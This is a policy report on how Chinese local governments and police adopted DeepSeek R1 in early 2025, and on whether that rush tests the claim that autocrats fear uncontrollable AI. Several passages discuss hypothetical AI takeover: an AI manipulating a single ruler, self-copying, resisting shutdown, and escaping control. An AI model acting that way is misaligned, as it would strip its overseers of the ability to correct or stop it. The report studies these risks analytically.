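# The Rapid Adoption of DeepSeek by Chinese Local Governments and Police in 2025

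## DeepSeek's spread through Chinese government offices in early 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that anyone could download and run. Less than three weeks later, a district government in the southern city of Shenzhen had the model working on its own network. By early March, by one count, 72 provincial and city governments had it too. Officials used R1, or said they soon would, to draft documents, answer residents' questions and sort complaints. Police forces also began to try it.

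Some writers argue that autocrats are slow to deploy AI because they fear losing control of it, a view this report calls the restraint claim. Loss of control here means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it, in a way they cannot readily correct or stop. China in early 2025 looks like a counterexample, since officials in an autocracy adopted a brand-new model within weeks. The rush may show that autocrats do not fear uncontrollable AI, or only that local officials saw nothing to fear in a program that edits memos. Much depends on what the offices actually installed, and the public record on that is thinner than one might expect from the number 72.

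### Running the model in-house

R1 is a large language model, an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, draft documents and reason in words. DeepSeek developed it through large-scale reinforcement learning, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025). In this method, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. R1 is a "reasoning model", which writes out intermediate steps before answering and does best at mathematics, coding and other multi-step problems.

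R1 was unusual for a government office because the office could hold its own copy. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The full version has 671 billion of them. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review article by Qing-Long Han, Yang Tang and colleagues, records that the company released R1 and a sibling model, R1-Zero, in this form on the same day. R1 also carries the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets people use, alter and share it without paying.

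In a local deployment, an office runs the model on hardware that it or its contractor controls. Its questions stay on that hardware, so DeepSeek cannot read them, and the company cannot change or withdraw the model. If the office uses DeepSeek's online service instead, every question goes to the company's servers, and the company decides which version of the model answers.

DeepSeek could be installed quickly. According to *CityUHK Launches DeepSeek R1 AI on Campus* (Man, 2025), City University of Hong Kong had R1 on its own servers by 7 February, open to all students and staff. For buyers without a technical department, manufacturers began to sell machines with the chips and model already installed. Lenovo's version started at 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000) and took a few hours to install, according to Huanqiu's report on this market, *AI一体机市场“狂飙”,国产大模型落地引领市场新潮流*. A machine at that price almost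 certainly ran one of the smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside the full R1, which needs far more powerful equipment. Two offices that both announced they were using DeepSeek could therefore have had machines of very different ability.

Officials mostly praised local deployment for keeping data inside government systems. The Chinese newspaper Modern Express, in *“AI数智员工”将带来哪些变革* (2025), an article compiled from other outlets' reports, cites an interview with Xi Wei, deputy director of the data bureau in Shenzhen's Longgang district. Xi said the greatest significance of local deployment was that government data did not leave the government's domain, so offices could boldly give it to the model for analysis. Local deployment controls who sees the data, but it does not make the model's answers more predictable.

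Chinese agencies usually installed DeepSeek on the government external network, which they use for unclassified work and which is separate from the public internet. English-language reports often call it the extranet. The word "external" only distinguishes it from the internal network that agencies keep for classified work. In Ordos, a city in Inner Mongolia, the data bureau installed R1 on this external network and connected it to a database application that staff already used. The model ran entirely inside the network and sent nothing to the internet, according to China Daily's *Ordos data bureau deploys DeepSeek-R1 model* (2025).

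Many localities also had a government cloud, a set of shared data centres on which various bureaus ran their software. All 31 provincial-level regions and 95% of the cities one tier below had built one, according to CAICT's *政府数智化转型发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2026), a survey of digital government from a state research institute. A bureau with spare computing power could add R1 much as it would any other program. But Thome (2025) writes in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* that shortages of computing infrastructure and energy in many parts of the country slowed adoption.

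### Provinces, cities, districts and the police

"Local government" in China covers several tiers, and the reports switch between them with little explanation. The mainland's 31 provincial-level regions are directly below the central government. Most are provinces, some are autonomous regions such as Inner Mongolia, and four are cities that rank as provinces, including Beijing. The next tier has about 330 units, most of them cities. A city at this level is a large territory that often includes farmland and smaller towns, and it is divided into urban districts and counties. Shenzhen is a city in Guangdong province, and Longgang and Futian are two of its districts. Haizhu, which also adopted DeepSeek in February 2025, is a district of Guangzhou, the provincial capital.

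Each tier of government has its own bureaus. In most cases where the installer is known, the bureau in charge of data and online services installed DeepSeek. Chen Geng, who heads the infrastructure division of Guangzhou's data administration, told the state newspaper China Daily in *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (2025) that DeepSeek's openness lowered the threshold for provincial, municipal and county offices. Districts and cities did not have to wait for the tier above them.

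A public security bureau is the police authority of a province, city or county. It belongs to the government at its own level but also answers to the police authority one level above, up to the Ministry of Public Security in Beijing. Police forces also have a separate information network. A city's announcement that all its departments can use DeepSeek therefore does not mean that detectives are using it on their case files. A police force can also install the model without the city's announcement mentioning it.

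### From the release to early March

Longgang was the first government body in Shenzhen to install R1. It set up the full 671-billion-parameter version in the early hours of 8 February and opened it on the government network the same day, Modern Express reported. This was 19 days after the model's release, eight of which fell in the Lunar New Year holiday. The model was available to every department in the district, according to Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025), and served more than 20,000 civil servants, according to Xinhua's *Chinese cities embrace DeepSeek-powered services to accelerate smart governance* (2025).

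Global Times also reported that Longgang had launched 34 government AI applications since 2024, all on Chinese models. Futian had run a language model for government work, based on Pangu, since July 2023, and in February 2025 it connected DeepSeek and called the result version 2.0, according to the Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet for Hong Kong legislators. In both districts, the February news was partly about adding a better model to existing systems, so the speed of adoption is less surprising than the dates alone suggest.

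Shenzhen's city government adopted DeepSeek at almost the same time as its districts. Its data bureau finished installing the full R1 on the city's government cloud on 10 February. According to EyeShenzhen, the installation went through functional, security and stress tests, including simulations of peak data loads, and the city opened the service to all its agencies on 16 February. Later reports use either date.

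Futian district had announced the launch of its 70 DeepSeek-based "AI employees" by Saturday 15 February 2025. Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees and first national AI goverance regulations* (2025), which appeared on Monday 17 February, cites a statement that the district had posted on its WeChat account two days earlier. Xinhua's launch date of 18 February is therefore too late. Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China's Cities Roll Out 'AI Public Servants'* mentions the launch together with the citywide opening on the 16th. Small discrepancies like this are typical of the record, which consists largely of press notices that may date the installation, the announcement or the day staff could log in.

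By 17 February, at least eight cities had announced that they had integrated DeepSeek into local government services, according to China Daily. They included Guangzhou and Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. Two days later, it emerged that the north-eastern province of Liaoning had connected the model to its province-wide public hotline, according to Global Times' *Chinese localities adopt DeepSeek as application of AI accelerates in China* (2025). Haizhu followed on 26 February. Beijing's municipal government began using DeepSeek on 4 March, in an application that advises businesses around the clock on registration and forms.

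That was Beijing's municipal government. Thome pointed out at the end of March that the central government had not announced whether it would adopt DeepSeek. Anything the rush reveals about fear, or the lack of it, therefore applies mainly to municipal and district officials rather than the national leadership.

### What the figure of 72 counts

The best-known count of governments using DeepSeek comes from Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank. On 10 March it reported that 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek, a figure that reached English-language readers through Thome's article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. China has roughly 360 governments in the top two tiers of local government. If all 72 are in those tiers, about one in five had adopted the model within seven weeks of its release.

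Adoption plainly spread fast in late February, but the ninefold difference between this figure and the eight cities China Daily reported three weeks earlier does not measure its growth. The counts come from different sources, and the newspaper gave "at least eight" as a minimum, without claiming to have done a survey.

The phrase "fully deployed" may also exaggerate. Zhiding's list includes Beijing, where Thome describes a single advice service for businesses that was less than a week old when the list came out. In Guiyang, a provincial capital in the south-west, she describes an "initial deployment" in a chatbot, a hotline and a system for dispatching emergency services. An office seems to have qualified by announcing that the model was running somewhere in its systems. The total does not show how many people used the model, how often or for what.

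An announcement of "deployment" can mean anything from an account on an online platform to a custom-built system. CAICT and Peking University's *政务智能体发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which Chinese agencies acquire AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps with software tools and little supervision. The cheapest is an account on a ready-made online platform, which needs no technical work from the agency. An agency can also keep its existing software and connect it to a model for particular tasks, such as sorting hotline complaints or filling in forms. The most demanding option is a system built around one department's own data, rules and procedures, for work such as emergency command or monitoring market risks. These categories describe agents, but simpler tools also range from ready-made to custom-built.

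Four early adopters all deployed DeepSeek, but deployment meant something different in each. Suzhou, in Jiangsu province, put R1 and another DeepSeek model on a public computing platform, where users could query them or adapt them with their own data. This was closer to offering a utility than to changing how clerks work. Hohhot had finished its installation by 17 February, but the official in charge described its uses as plans, starting with the complaints hotline. Each of Futian's "AI employees" was one user account, and a department typically had one or two. Haizhu made DeepSeek a larger part of daily work by building a document assistant into the office software of all government staff in the district, as China Daily's *Integration of DeepSeek into office system boosts efficiency in Haizhu* (2025) describes.

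Some announcements were also exaggerated. Li, Ruan and Wu write in *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, an article on the problems of using DeepSeek in government services, that some places adopted the model because others had, with little thought about need or effect, and that a few exaggerated in their publicity. All three work for a research institute whose affiliated company sells its own DeepSeek-based system to ministries and provinces. Their article ends by promoting that system, so they have a commercial interest in warning against careless installation. But people who sell to governments have little to gain from falsely accusing them of exaggeration. Conflicting claims about who was first also suggest exaggeration. Xinhua calls Shenzhen the first city in the country to announce DeepSeek in government services, while the account on Shenzhen's own website describes the city only as the first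 in Guangdong.

Li and colleagues report that more than 100 "government units" connected to DeepSeek. This is consistent with Zhiding's figure of 72, because a unit can be a single bureau or district, while Zhiding lists provinces and cities and does not count districts such as Longgang, Futian or Haizhu separately. The figure of 72 may therefore understate adoption at the lowest levels of government, where much of the early activity took place. It would also miss any office that installed the model without announcing it, which is more likely for police and security work than for a hotline.

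Plans can also be mistaken for systems already in use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, has made available a document from the south-eastern city of Xiamen that lists over 100 potential uses of AI for the city and its districts. A few entries specifically recommend DeepSeek. Each entry has contact details, presumably so that companies can pitch for the work.

Procurement contracts name a buyer, a seller and a price, but a count based on them would include the large custom systems and miss many of the small installations that made up the first wave. The model is free to download, and an office that runs it on an existing government cloud may sign no new contract. The cheapest ready-made boxes may also cost too little to require an office to invite bids.

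According to CAICT's February 2026 report, governments in every provincial-level region of mainland China, from Beijing and Guangdong to Tibet and Xinjiang, were using large models a year after R1's release. The coast and the interior had similar numbers of deployments, though coastal regions used them for more purposes and integrated them more closely into their work. These findings cover all large models, not just DeepSeek's, and a province counts as using them if it has even one system.

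## The claim that fear of losing control holds autocrats back

Autocrats spend much of their careers making sure that no rival can displace them, so the restraint claim holds that they ought to be wary of a machine that might. Three well-known people have argued along these lines: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology; Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX; and Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian whose book *Nexus* (2024) deals with AI and political power. All three made their arguments before DeepSeek released R1, and none was predicting whether local government offices, such as those in Shenzhen's districts, would use AI to draft documents.

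### Why a ruling party might refuse to build AGI

Tegmark's argument in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI "capable of performing essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level". He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so he calls the contest to build it a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody can control AGI, the country that builds it first loses its power to the machine along with everyone else.

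Tegmark applied this argument to China in November 2024 at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, when a moderator asked him how America should respond to its rival. According to the organisers' account, *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, he said the Chinese government had no incentive to join a race to AGI. "They like their power," he said, and he asked why they would let a Chinese company build AGI and lose control. He expected Washington to reason the same way, and each government to impose safety standards on its own companies, as governments do for medicines and aircraft. He expected the two governments would then press other countries to stay away from AGI until somebody had solved the control problem.

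This argument requires only that Chinese leaders want to stay in office, not that they care about humanity or trust the United States. In replies to readers beneath his essay, Tegmark rejected the idea that either country would hold back only as part of a deal. But he also wrote that self-interest had not yet had this effect, because leaders on both sides had not fully understood what they stood to lose. His claim is therefore about what Chinese leaders would do if they shared his view, which is weaker than saying they already hold back. It is also harder to refute, since he can attribute any sign of haste to leaders who do not yet understand the risk.

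Several readers of the essay doubted that self-interest would always make an autocrat hold back. A leader might accept some risk of losing control if he believed that a hostile power would otherwise get a controllable AGI first. If he put the chance of his own system escaping at one in five and thought a rival's success would destroy him anyway, he would probably go ahead despite his fear. Tegmark's reply works only if loss of control is close to certain, because then the rival would lose control of its AGI too. So the disagreement is largely about how likely loss of control is and what leaders believe their rivals will do.

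Events since then give Tegmark's prediction little support. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (November 2026) described Chinese AI companies talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the underlying idea "very plain". Executives would be unlikely to talk this way in public if the Party had told them to keep away from AGI.

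### Musk's warning to Chinese officials

Musk made his version of the argument with an anecdote in July 2023, during a live audio conversation on Twitter with two members of Congress. He said that on a visit six weeks earlier he had warned senior Chinese leaders that a digital superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could usurp the power of the Communist Party. He thought that this "resonated", because "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence". He also said he believed the Chinese were concerned about the risk and were taking action on regulation, as Butts reported in *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*.

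The evidence that the warning resonated is Musk's own impression, and officials who want a foreign investor's goodwill have good reason to respond politely to his worries. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) describes his meetings, including those with the ministers for commerce and technology and, on 1 June, the Party secretary of Shanghai. Reuters reported that he also met Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, the Party's sixth-ranking official, though neither Musk nor the government disclosed the meeting.

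Musk had his own reasons to present Beijing as cooperative. Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai, and he acknowledged on the call that he had "some vested interests in China", as Edgerton reported in the Deccan Herald. Mike Gallagher, one of the two congressmen, disagreed with him and questioned whether China had ever played a constructive role in global institutions.

Musk's warning could not have prompted China's rules on generative AI, because the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), had published a draft on 11 April 2023, seven weeks before he arrived. The CAC issued the final rules in the same week as Musk's broadcast, and they were in several respects milder than the draft. At most, he could have influenced the revisions of June and early July. The CAC has also required large platforms to register recommendation systems that could sway public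 opinion since March 2022, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026).

His story may still be partly true, in that officials may have listened and some may have worried. That would be evidence that a few senior people took a hypothetical superintelligence seriously in 2023, but little evidence of how they viewed the chatbots of the time.

### One ruler to manipulate

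Harari's argument is about who an AI could capture most easily, and it does not depend on the AI being better than people at everything. He sets out the steps in *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with the Romanian outlet Spotmedia.

He first argues that dictators have good reason to want AI, because it could process all the information that reaches the centre. Officials could not do this in the twentieth century, which is partly why centralised states such as the Soviet Union did worse than dispersed ones such as the United States.

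Harari argues that AI also endangers autocrats, who have usually had more to fear from their own subordinates than from popular revolt. No democratic revolution toppled a Soviet premier, but colleagues could overthrow one, as they did Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, or turn him into a puppet. An AI with a large role in government would be another powerful subordinate, and the autocrat might not know how to control it. Philosophy Now's review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, points out that an AI can't be sent to the gulag, so the usual threats would not work on it.

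Harari then argues that dictatorships are far more vulnerable to algorithmic takeover than democracies. In a highly centralised state, an AI would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual", while an AI that learned to manipulate an American president could still meet opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies.

The comparison is persuasive up to a point, but it treats an autocracy as a single person. A speaker in a discussion published by the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, said that Xi Jinping is China's most powerful leader since Mao, but that he and other senior officials don't deal with most of the details that shape Chinese AI. Harari could fairly answer that nobody below Xi could overrule him if an AI gained control of him. But if senior officials leave those details to others, any fear Xi has of losing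 control might never reach the people who choose software for a city's complaints hotline.

Harari also gives dictators a reason to be afraid without showing that they are. He comes closest when he remarks that the last thing a dictator wants is to create something stronger than himself that he cannot control. He names no autocrat who has held back for this reason, and his main example of an autocracy using AI is evidence against the claim, because it shows a government letting software trigger punishments. In Iran, he says, facial recognition cameras identify women driving without a hijab and the system punishes them at once, for instance by confiscating the car. Harari's greatest fear is of surveillance states run by millions of AIs, and he would hardly fear this if he expected dictators' caution to prevent it.

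### What Chinese officials have written

Official documents are better evidence of fear than Musk's recollections. In September 2024, four months before R1's release, China published an AI safety framework under the CAC's guidance. The framework did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, calls this China's first explicit scenario of the kind. A revised framework in September 2025 added a principle about preventing loss of control, and in July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". According to jacquesthibs, the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned in November 2026 that AI might come to pursue aims that conflict with what people expect of it, and so endanger humanity's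 existence. Matt Sheehan, an American researcher on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

At least some Chinese officials had put this fear in writing before the DeepSeek rush began. But the restraint claim requires both that autocrats fear losing control and that this fear slows them down. The documents support only the first part. The 2024 framework described future AI, and the Qiushi article does not call for slowing down. The national "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, does not seem to reflect a frightened government either. It aims to spread AI through the economy, research, government and everyday life, according to Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*.

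Fear of other countries' AI may even speed up adoption, because it gives officials a reason to want more capable AI at home. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security.

### A broad and a narrow version

The claim that "autocrats fear AI they cannot control" can lead to two different predictions. The broad one is that fear slows all government use of AI, including chatbots that draft letters. The narrow one is that it slows only the use of systems with real power, such as those that can order arrests or move money without anyone's approval, or those so capable that officials could no longer overrule them.

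Tegmark holds the narrow version. His essay recommends going "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars, medical research tools and even today's military AI. *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* (Davies, 2024), which draws on an interview from the same week as his Lisbon appearance, reports that Tegmark's biggest fear was AGI, not generative AI such as ChatGPT. R1 is the same general kind of model as ChatGPT, so a Chinese district that installs it to edit memos is doing roughly what Tegmark advises, provided that it meets reasonable safety standards.

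Musk spoke only of superintelligence. Harari's condition is that an autocrat gives AIs "too much power", which doesn't require a particular level of intelligence and so is more relevant to ordinary software. A model that summarises residents' complaints for a mayor already has some influence over what the mayor knows. If models did this at every level of government, up to the national leadership, Harari's worry would apply even if each model only wrote summaries. A few dozen cities and districts running their own copies of R1 fell far short of that.

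None of the three asserts the broad version, which arises when people summarize the arguments and leave out the conditions. Such summaries also leave unclear who is supposed to be afraid of doing what. Tegmark and Musk were talking about national leaders deciding whether to let anyone build a dangerous system, a decision that the local officials who installed R1 did not face.

The narrow version has its own weakness, because its defenders can define "real power" however they need to. Readers of Tegmark's essay raised a similar problem with "tool AI". If the term means AI that people can control, then recommending it amounts to recommending that AI be safe, without settling which systems qualify. Tegmark replied that companies should have to demonstrate control before release. That may be a reasonable rule for regulators, but it does not help anyone predict what an autocrat will do. After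 an autocrat deployed a system, a defender of the narrow version could always say that the autocrat must have thought it controllable.

Testing the narrow version requires a measure of a system's power that does not depend on whether the government adopted it. One candidate is delegated authority, the range of actions a system may take without a person approving each one. A program that suggests replies to complaints has almost none, even if every office in the country uses it, while one that closes complaints, fines residents or sends out patrols has more. The stakes also matter, since a mistaken arrest does more harm than a badly worded memo. If the narrow version is right, officials should become slower and more careful as authority and stakes rise. How quickly they adopted drafting tools is weak evidence for or against it.

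### Two worries that are easily confused with it

Autocrats have other reasons to distrust AI, and these can lead to precautions that look similar. One is that a model may say forbidden things. If a chatbot accurately describes the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 when a user asks about them, the Party objects to the content, but the system has not escaped anyone's control, and its operator can block the answer or retrain the model. Hostile people can also use an obedient model to produce such content. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (The News International, 2026) reports that the main risk in Chen's article was to the stability of Party rule. He warned of propaganda using fake video and audio. A fabricated clip of Xi, for example, could spread instantly and cause unrest, although the model that produced it would be doing exactly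 what its user wanted.

A model may also misjudge the public. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that repression spoils the data an AI learns from, because people who fear punishment hide what they think. He tested this on censorship in China. According to the abstract of his paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. The drop in accuracy was larger during crises, when people reveal their true preferences. More data did not easily fix the problem, but data from freer countries helped. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise suggests training on posts from X or Facebook, though it warns that this has limits too.

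Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) contrasts Harari's sweeping argument with Yang's tests of specific hypotheses against data. But Yang's result concerns how useful AI is to a repressive government. An autocrat who accepted it would distrust AI because he expected poor advice, which is hardly a reason to fear a takeover.

Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a related problem that would remain even with better data. Any system that looks for dangerous people needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A low threshold leads officials to harass innocent people, which causes resentment, while a high one misses real opponents. Because real opponents are rare, even an accurate system can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all or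 nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag 1% of everyone else, about 10,000 people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a threat.

Officials can reduce the harm by having a person check each alert, but this creates a backlog that wastes much of the machine's speed. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autonomy trade-off. It makes the restraint claim harder to test, because a police force that requires an officer to approve every alert may fear losing control of the system, or may have noticed that most of its alerts are wrong.

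## Whether the rush contradicts the claim: two readings

The few weeks of rapid adoption in early 2025 can support opposite conclusions about the restraint claim. One is that Chinese officials adopted an unfamiliar AI so readily that fear of losing control must matter little to them. The other is that they were only installing a writing aid, which gave them no good reason to fear losing control. Few if any commentators have treated the rush as a test of the claim, but several have made arguments for other purposes that support one reading or the other.

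### Why the rush may count against the claim

The offices that installed R1 in February 2025 had not trained it, and nobody outside DeepSeek had more than a few weeks' experience with it. Shenzhen first tested its installation's functions, security and handling of peak load, but such tests are better at finding crashes and leaks than at finding a model that acts against its operators' wishes. National guidelines for AI models in government came only months later. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief*, they covered monitoring public opinion and "assisting law enforcement" as well as paperwork. Police forces had already begun to experiment with DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, describe pilots in which police used it to combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers on the ground.

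Party leaders could have stopped the rush to adopt DeepSeek if it had alarmed them. Between 2020 and 2022, according to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, they suspended the stock market listing of the financial technology company Ant Group at the last minute, fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion, and gutted the for-profit tutoring industry. After R1's release, by contrast, they encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster, including in critical infrastructure.

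Competition may explain the difference. According to the same history, Beijing loosens its control over technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, China felt behind, and its economy was weak. The CAC's 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which was impossible. The CAC softened the rules after companies and scholars objected. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI, titled an analysis of the final rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". This shows that Beijing will give up some control to catch up with a rival, but the control it gave up was over companies and what their chatbots could say. The first reading holds only if Beijing would also risk losing control of the AI itself.

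Autocrats may also adopt AI because they want more control over people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence without a sudden takeover, points out that AI systems doing the work of officials would not build their own power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of conscience, provided that the government can control them. This reverses Harari's argument. If an autocrat's worst enemies are the subordinates he has had to guard against all his career, he may welcome machines that let him manage with fewer of them, even if the machines pose a danger he has only heard about.

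There is some evidence that fear of the public leads Chinese officials to buy AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of unrest across China since the early 2010s with government contracts for facial recognition. Local unrest led governments to buy more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest. But software that matches faces is very different from an AI that could defy its owner. The study shows that autocrats want AI that makes them stronger, which Harari accepts.

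The first reading also depends on a prediction about stronger systems. Some of Tegmark's readers thought rivalry could outweigh fear, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. It compares this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. A Jamestown Foundation analysis (2025) concludes that the Chinese party-state now sees artificial general intelligence (AGI) as attainable and necessary. Among other evidence, it cites Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Wu's ambitions are weak evidence of what Party leaders want, though the leaders evidently did not stop him from stating them.

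Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, comes closest to the first reading. His *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (2025) describes three stages of Chinese surveillance. The authorities first used cameras and databases to find out where people were. From the mid-2010s, AI systems also began to suggest what to do about them. Weber thinks models like DeepSeek's will start a third stage, in which AI agents act for the police, for instance by cancelling a trip planned by someone the state has ordered to stay in one area. An officer would still have to approve each action, but Weber expects most officers would click "confirm" without much thought because the system had always worked before.

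Weber calls over-reliance on autonomous AI the "ultimate question" for the Party. He therefore thinks the Party has good reason to worry but expects it to press on. His March 2025 account of police using AI agents was one informed observer's forecast, not a report of what any police force had done.

Governments that get used to relying on weak AI systems could find it harder to refuse strong ones later. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that a facial recognition network becomes hard to remove once a government has connected it to national identity databases, whoever is in power. A language model on a government cloud is much easier to switch off, at least while the staff still remember how to do the work without it.

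### Why it may hardly test the claim

In assistive use, a model drafts, sorts or suggests, and an official makes the decision. A model used this way can't take control of anything. If it writes a bad memo, the clerk can delete it, and if the bad memos continue, the data bureau can turn the model off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists an AI copying itself or resisting shutdown among the early signs of loss of control that researchers look for. A ruler who was very worried about such behavior could still approve every document assistant in Shenzhen, because the worry is about a different kind of use.

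Early reports mostly describe modest uses like these. At the end of March 2025, Thome wrote that AI in local government was still limited to services for the public and for businesses. She knew of no evidence that Beijing was using DeepSeek for surveillance or military purposes, though she thought it highly likely that Beijing would do so. Seven months later, Cheung and Lau reported military contracts and police pilots, but wrote that police mostly used DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents. Their source for this is a book published in 2024, before R1 existed, so it can't show how officers used DeepSeek, though it can support their remark that Chinese policing relies heavily on manpower.

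Technologies also tend to spread at different speeds depending on what can go wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that highly consequential tasks need a separate analysis because AI spreads slowly where safety is critical. Their argument is not specific to China. If they are right, even a government terrified of superintelligence would be expected to adopt drafting tools quickly.

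But their argument also poses a problem for the restraint claim. If AI spreads slowly through dangerous work everywhere, an autocrat who is slow to let AI command troops may only be as cautious as a hospital with a new diagnostic program, and his slowness would not show that he feared losing power to a machine. Supporting the claim would require evidence that autocracies are slower than other governments with similar technology, or that their officials give fear of losing control as the reason.

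Another point for the second reading is that local officials, not the ruler, chose the software, and they had their own motives. The best reply in defense of the first reading is that Party leaders could have stopped them and chose not to. This shows that the leaders did not fear these installations, but they may have been unafraid because the installations were harmless.

### An invented example

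A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why both readings can seem right. Suppose an official deploys a system when its benefit, B, is greater than the expected loss, p × L, where p is the chance of losing control of the system and L is the loss if that happens.

| Who decides, and about what | B | p | L, as this person counts it | p × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official, about a document assistant | 1 | 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.01 | Deploys |
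| A ruler, about autonomous command of armed units | 20 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | Refuses |
| A subordinate who bears a tenth of the loss, about the same armed units | 20 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | Deploys |

The document assistant is easily worth installing, since its benefit is 100 times its expected loss. The official would still install it if he thought the danger were fifty times greater. An official who has never heard of loss of control would install it too, so an observer can learn almost nothing from their choices about which of them is afraid. This is the main argument for the second reading.

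A ruler who has never thought about loss of control deploys the armed units, because he sees a benefit of 20 and no downside, while a ruler who believes the figures in the table refuses. A real decision about whether to deploy such units would therefore be much better evidence about the restraint claim than any number of document assistants.

The subordinate deploys the same units even though he agrees with the ruler about the danger. If the machine took over the state, he might lose his job or his life, but not control of the country, which he never had. The table also assumes that he gets the full benefit, perhaps as a promotion. If he got only a tenth of the benefit as well as a tenth of the loss, he would compare 2 with 10 and refuse, like the ruler. So in this example, delegation makes a system more dangerous only when the person who chooses the system gets a larger share of the benefit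 than of the loss.

Rivalry can lead the ruler to deploy the autonomous units even if he fears losing control as much as before. Suppose he believes that he has a 2% chance of losing a war without the units, that they would remove this risk, and that defeat would be a loss of 10,000, the same as losing control. Avoiding that risk is worth 200 to him, which brings the total benefit of the units to 220. This is more than the expected loss of 100, so he deploys them. The example illustrates the first reading's prediction that a fearful autocrat may act like a fearless one if he is afraid enough of a rival.

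### Unknown odds and small steps

The formula treats p as a known number, but nobody knows p for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a case in which scientists came closer to knowing the risk. Some Manhattan Project physicists feared that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked his colleague Arthur Compton how much risk was acceptable, and Compton answered three in a million. Calculations suggested that the real risk was lower, so the test went ahead. The ruler's 1% risk in the example is more than 3,000 times Compton's limit.

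Oppenheimer's team could use known physics to estimate the danger, but officials have no comparable theory for estimating the chance of losing control of an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes assessing this risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Tests for self-copying or resistance to shutdown can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but estimating the probability of losing control still takes a lot of guesswork.

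Officials may also misjudge whether a system is safe. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that autonomous AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because threats don't work on it. On this account, regimes will discover the problem only as the technology develops in ways they can't align or punish, and by then they may already be using it. If so, autocrats have good reason to fear autonomous AI but may still deploy it too early. Officials could also reject a safe system, which would look like the restraint the claim predicts.

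An autocrat's estimate is especially likely to be too low if it depends on reports from below. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how lower-level officials in a dictatorship adjust their figures to look competent, for example by hiding incidents when their superiors want stability. Companies that sell surveillance systems may also overstate the systems' reliability. Under the formula, a ruler could therefore deeply fear losing control and still approve a dangerous system, because everyone who knew about its failures had a reason to keep quiet.

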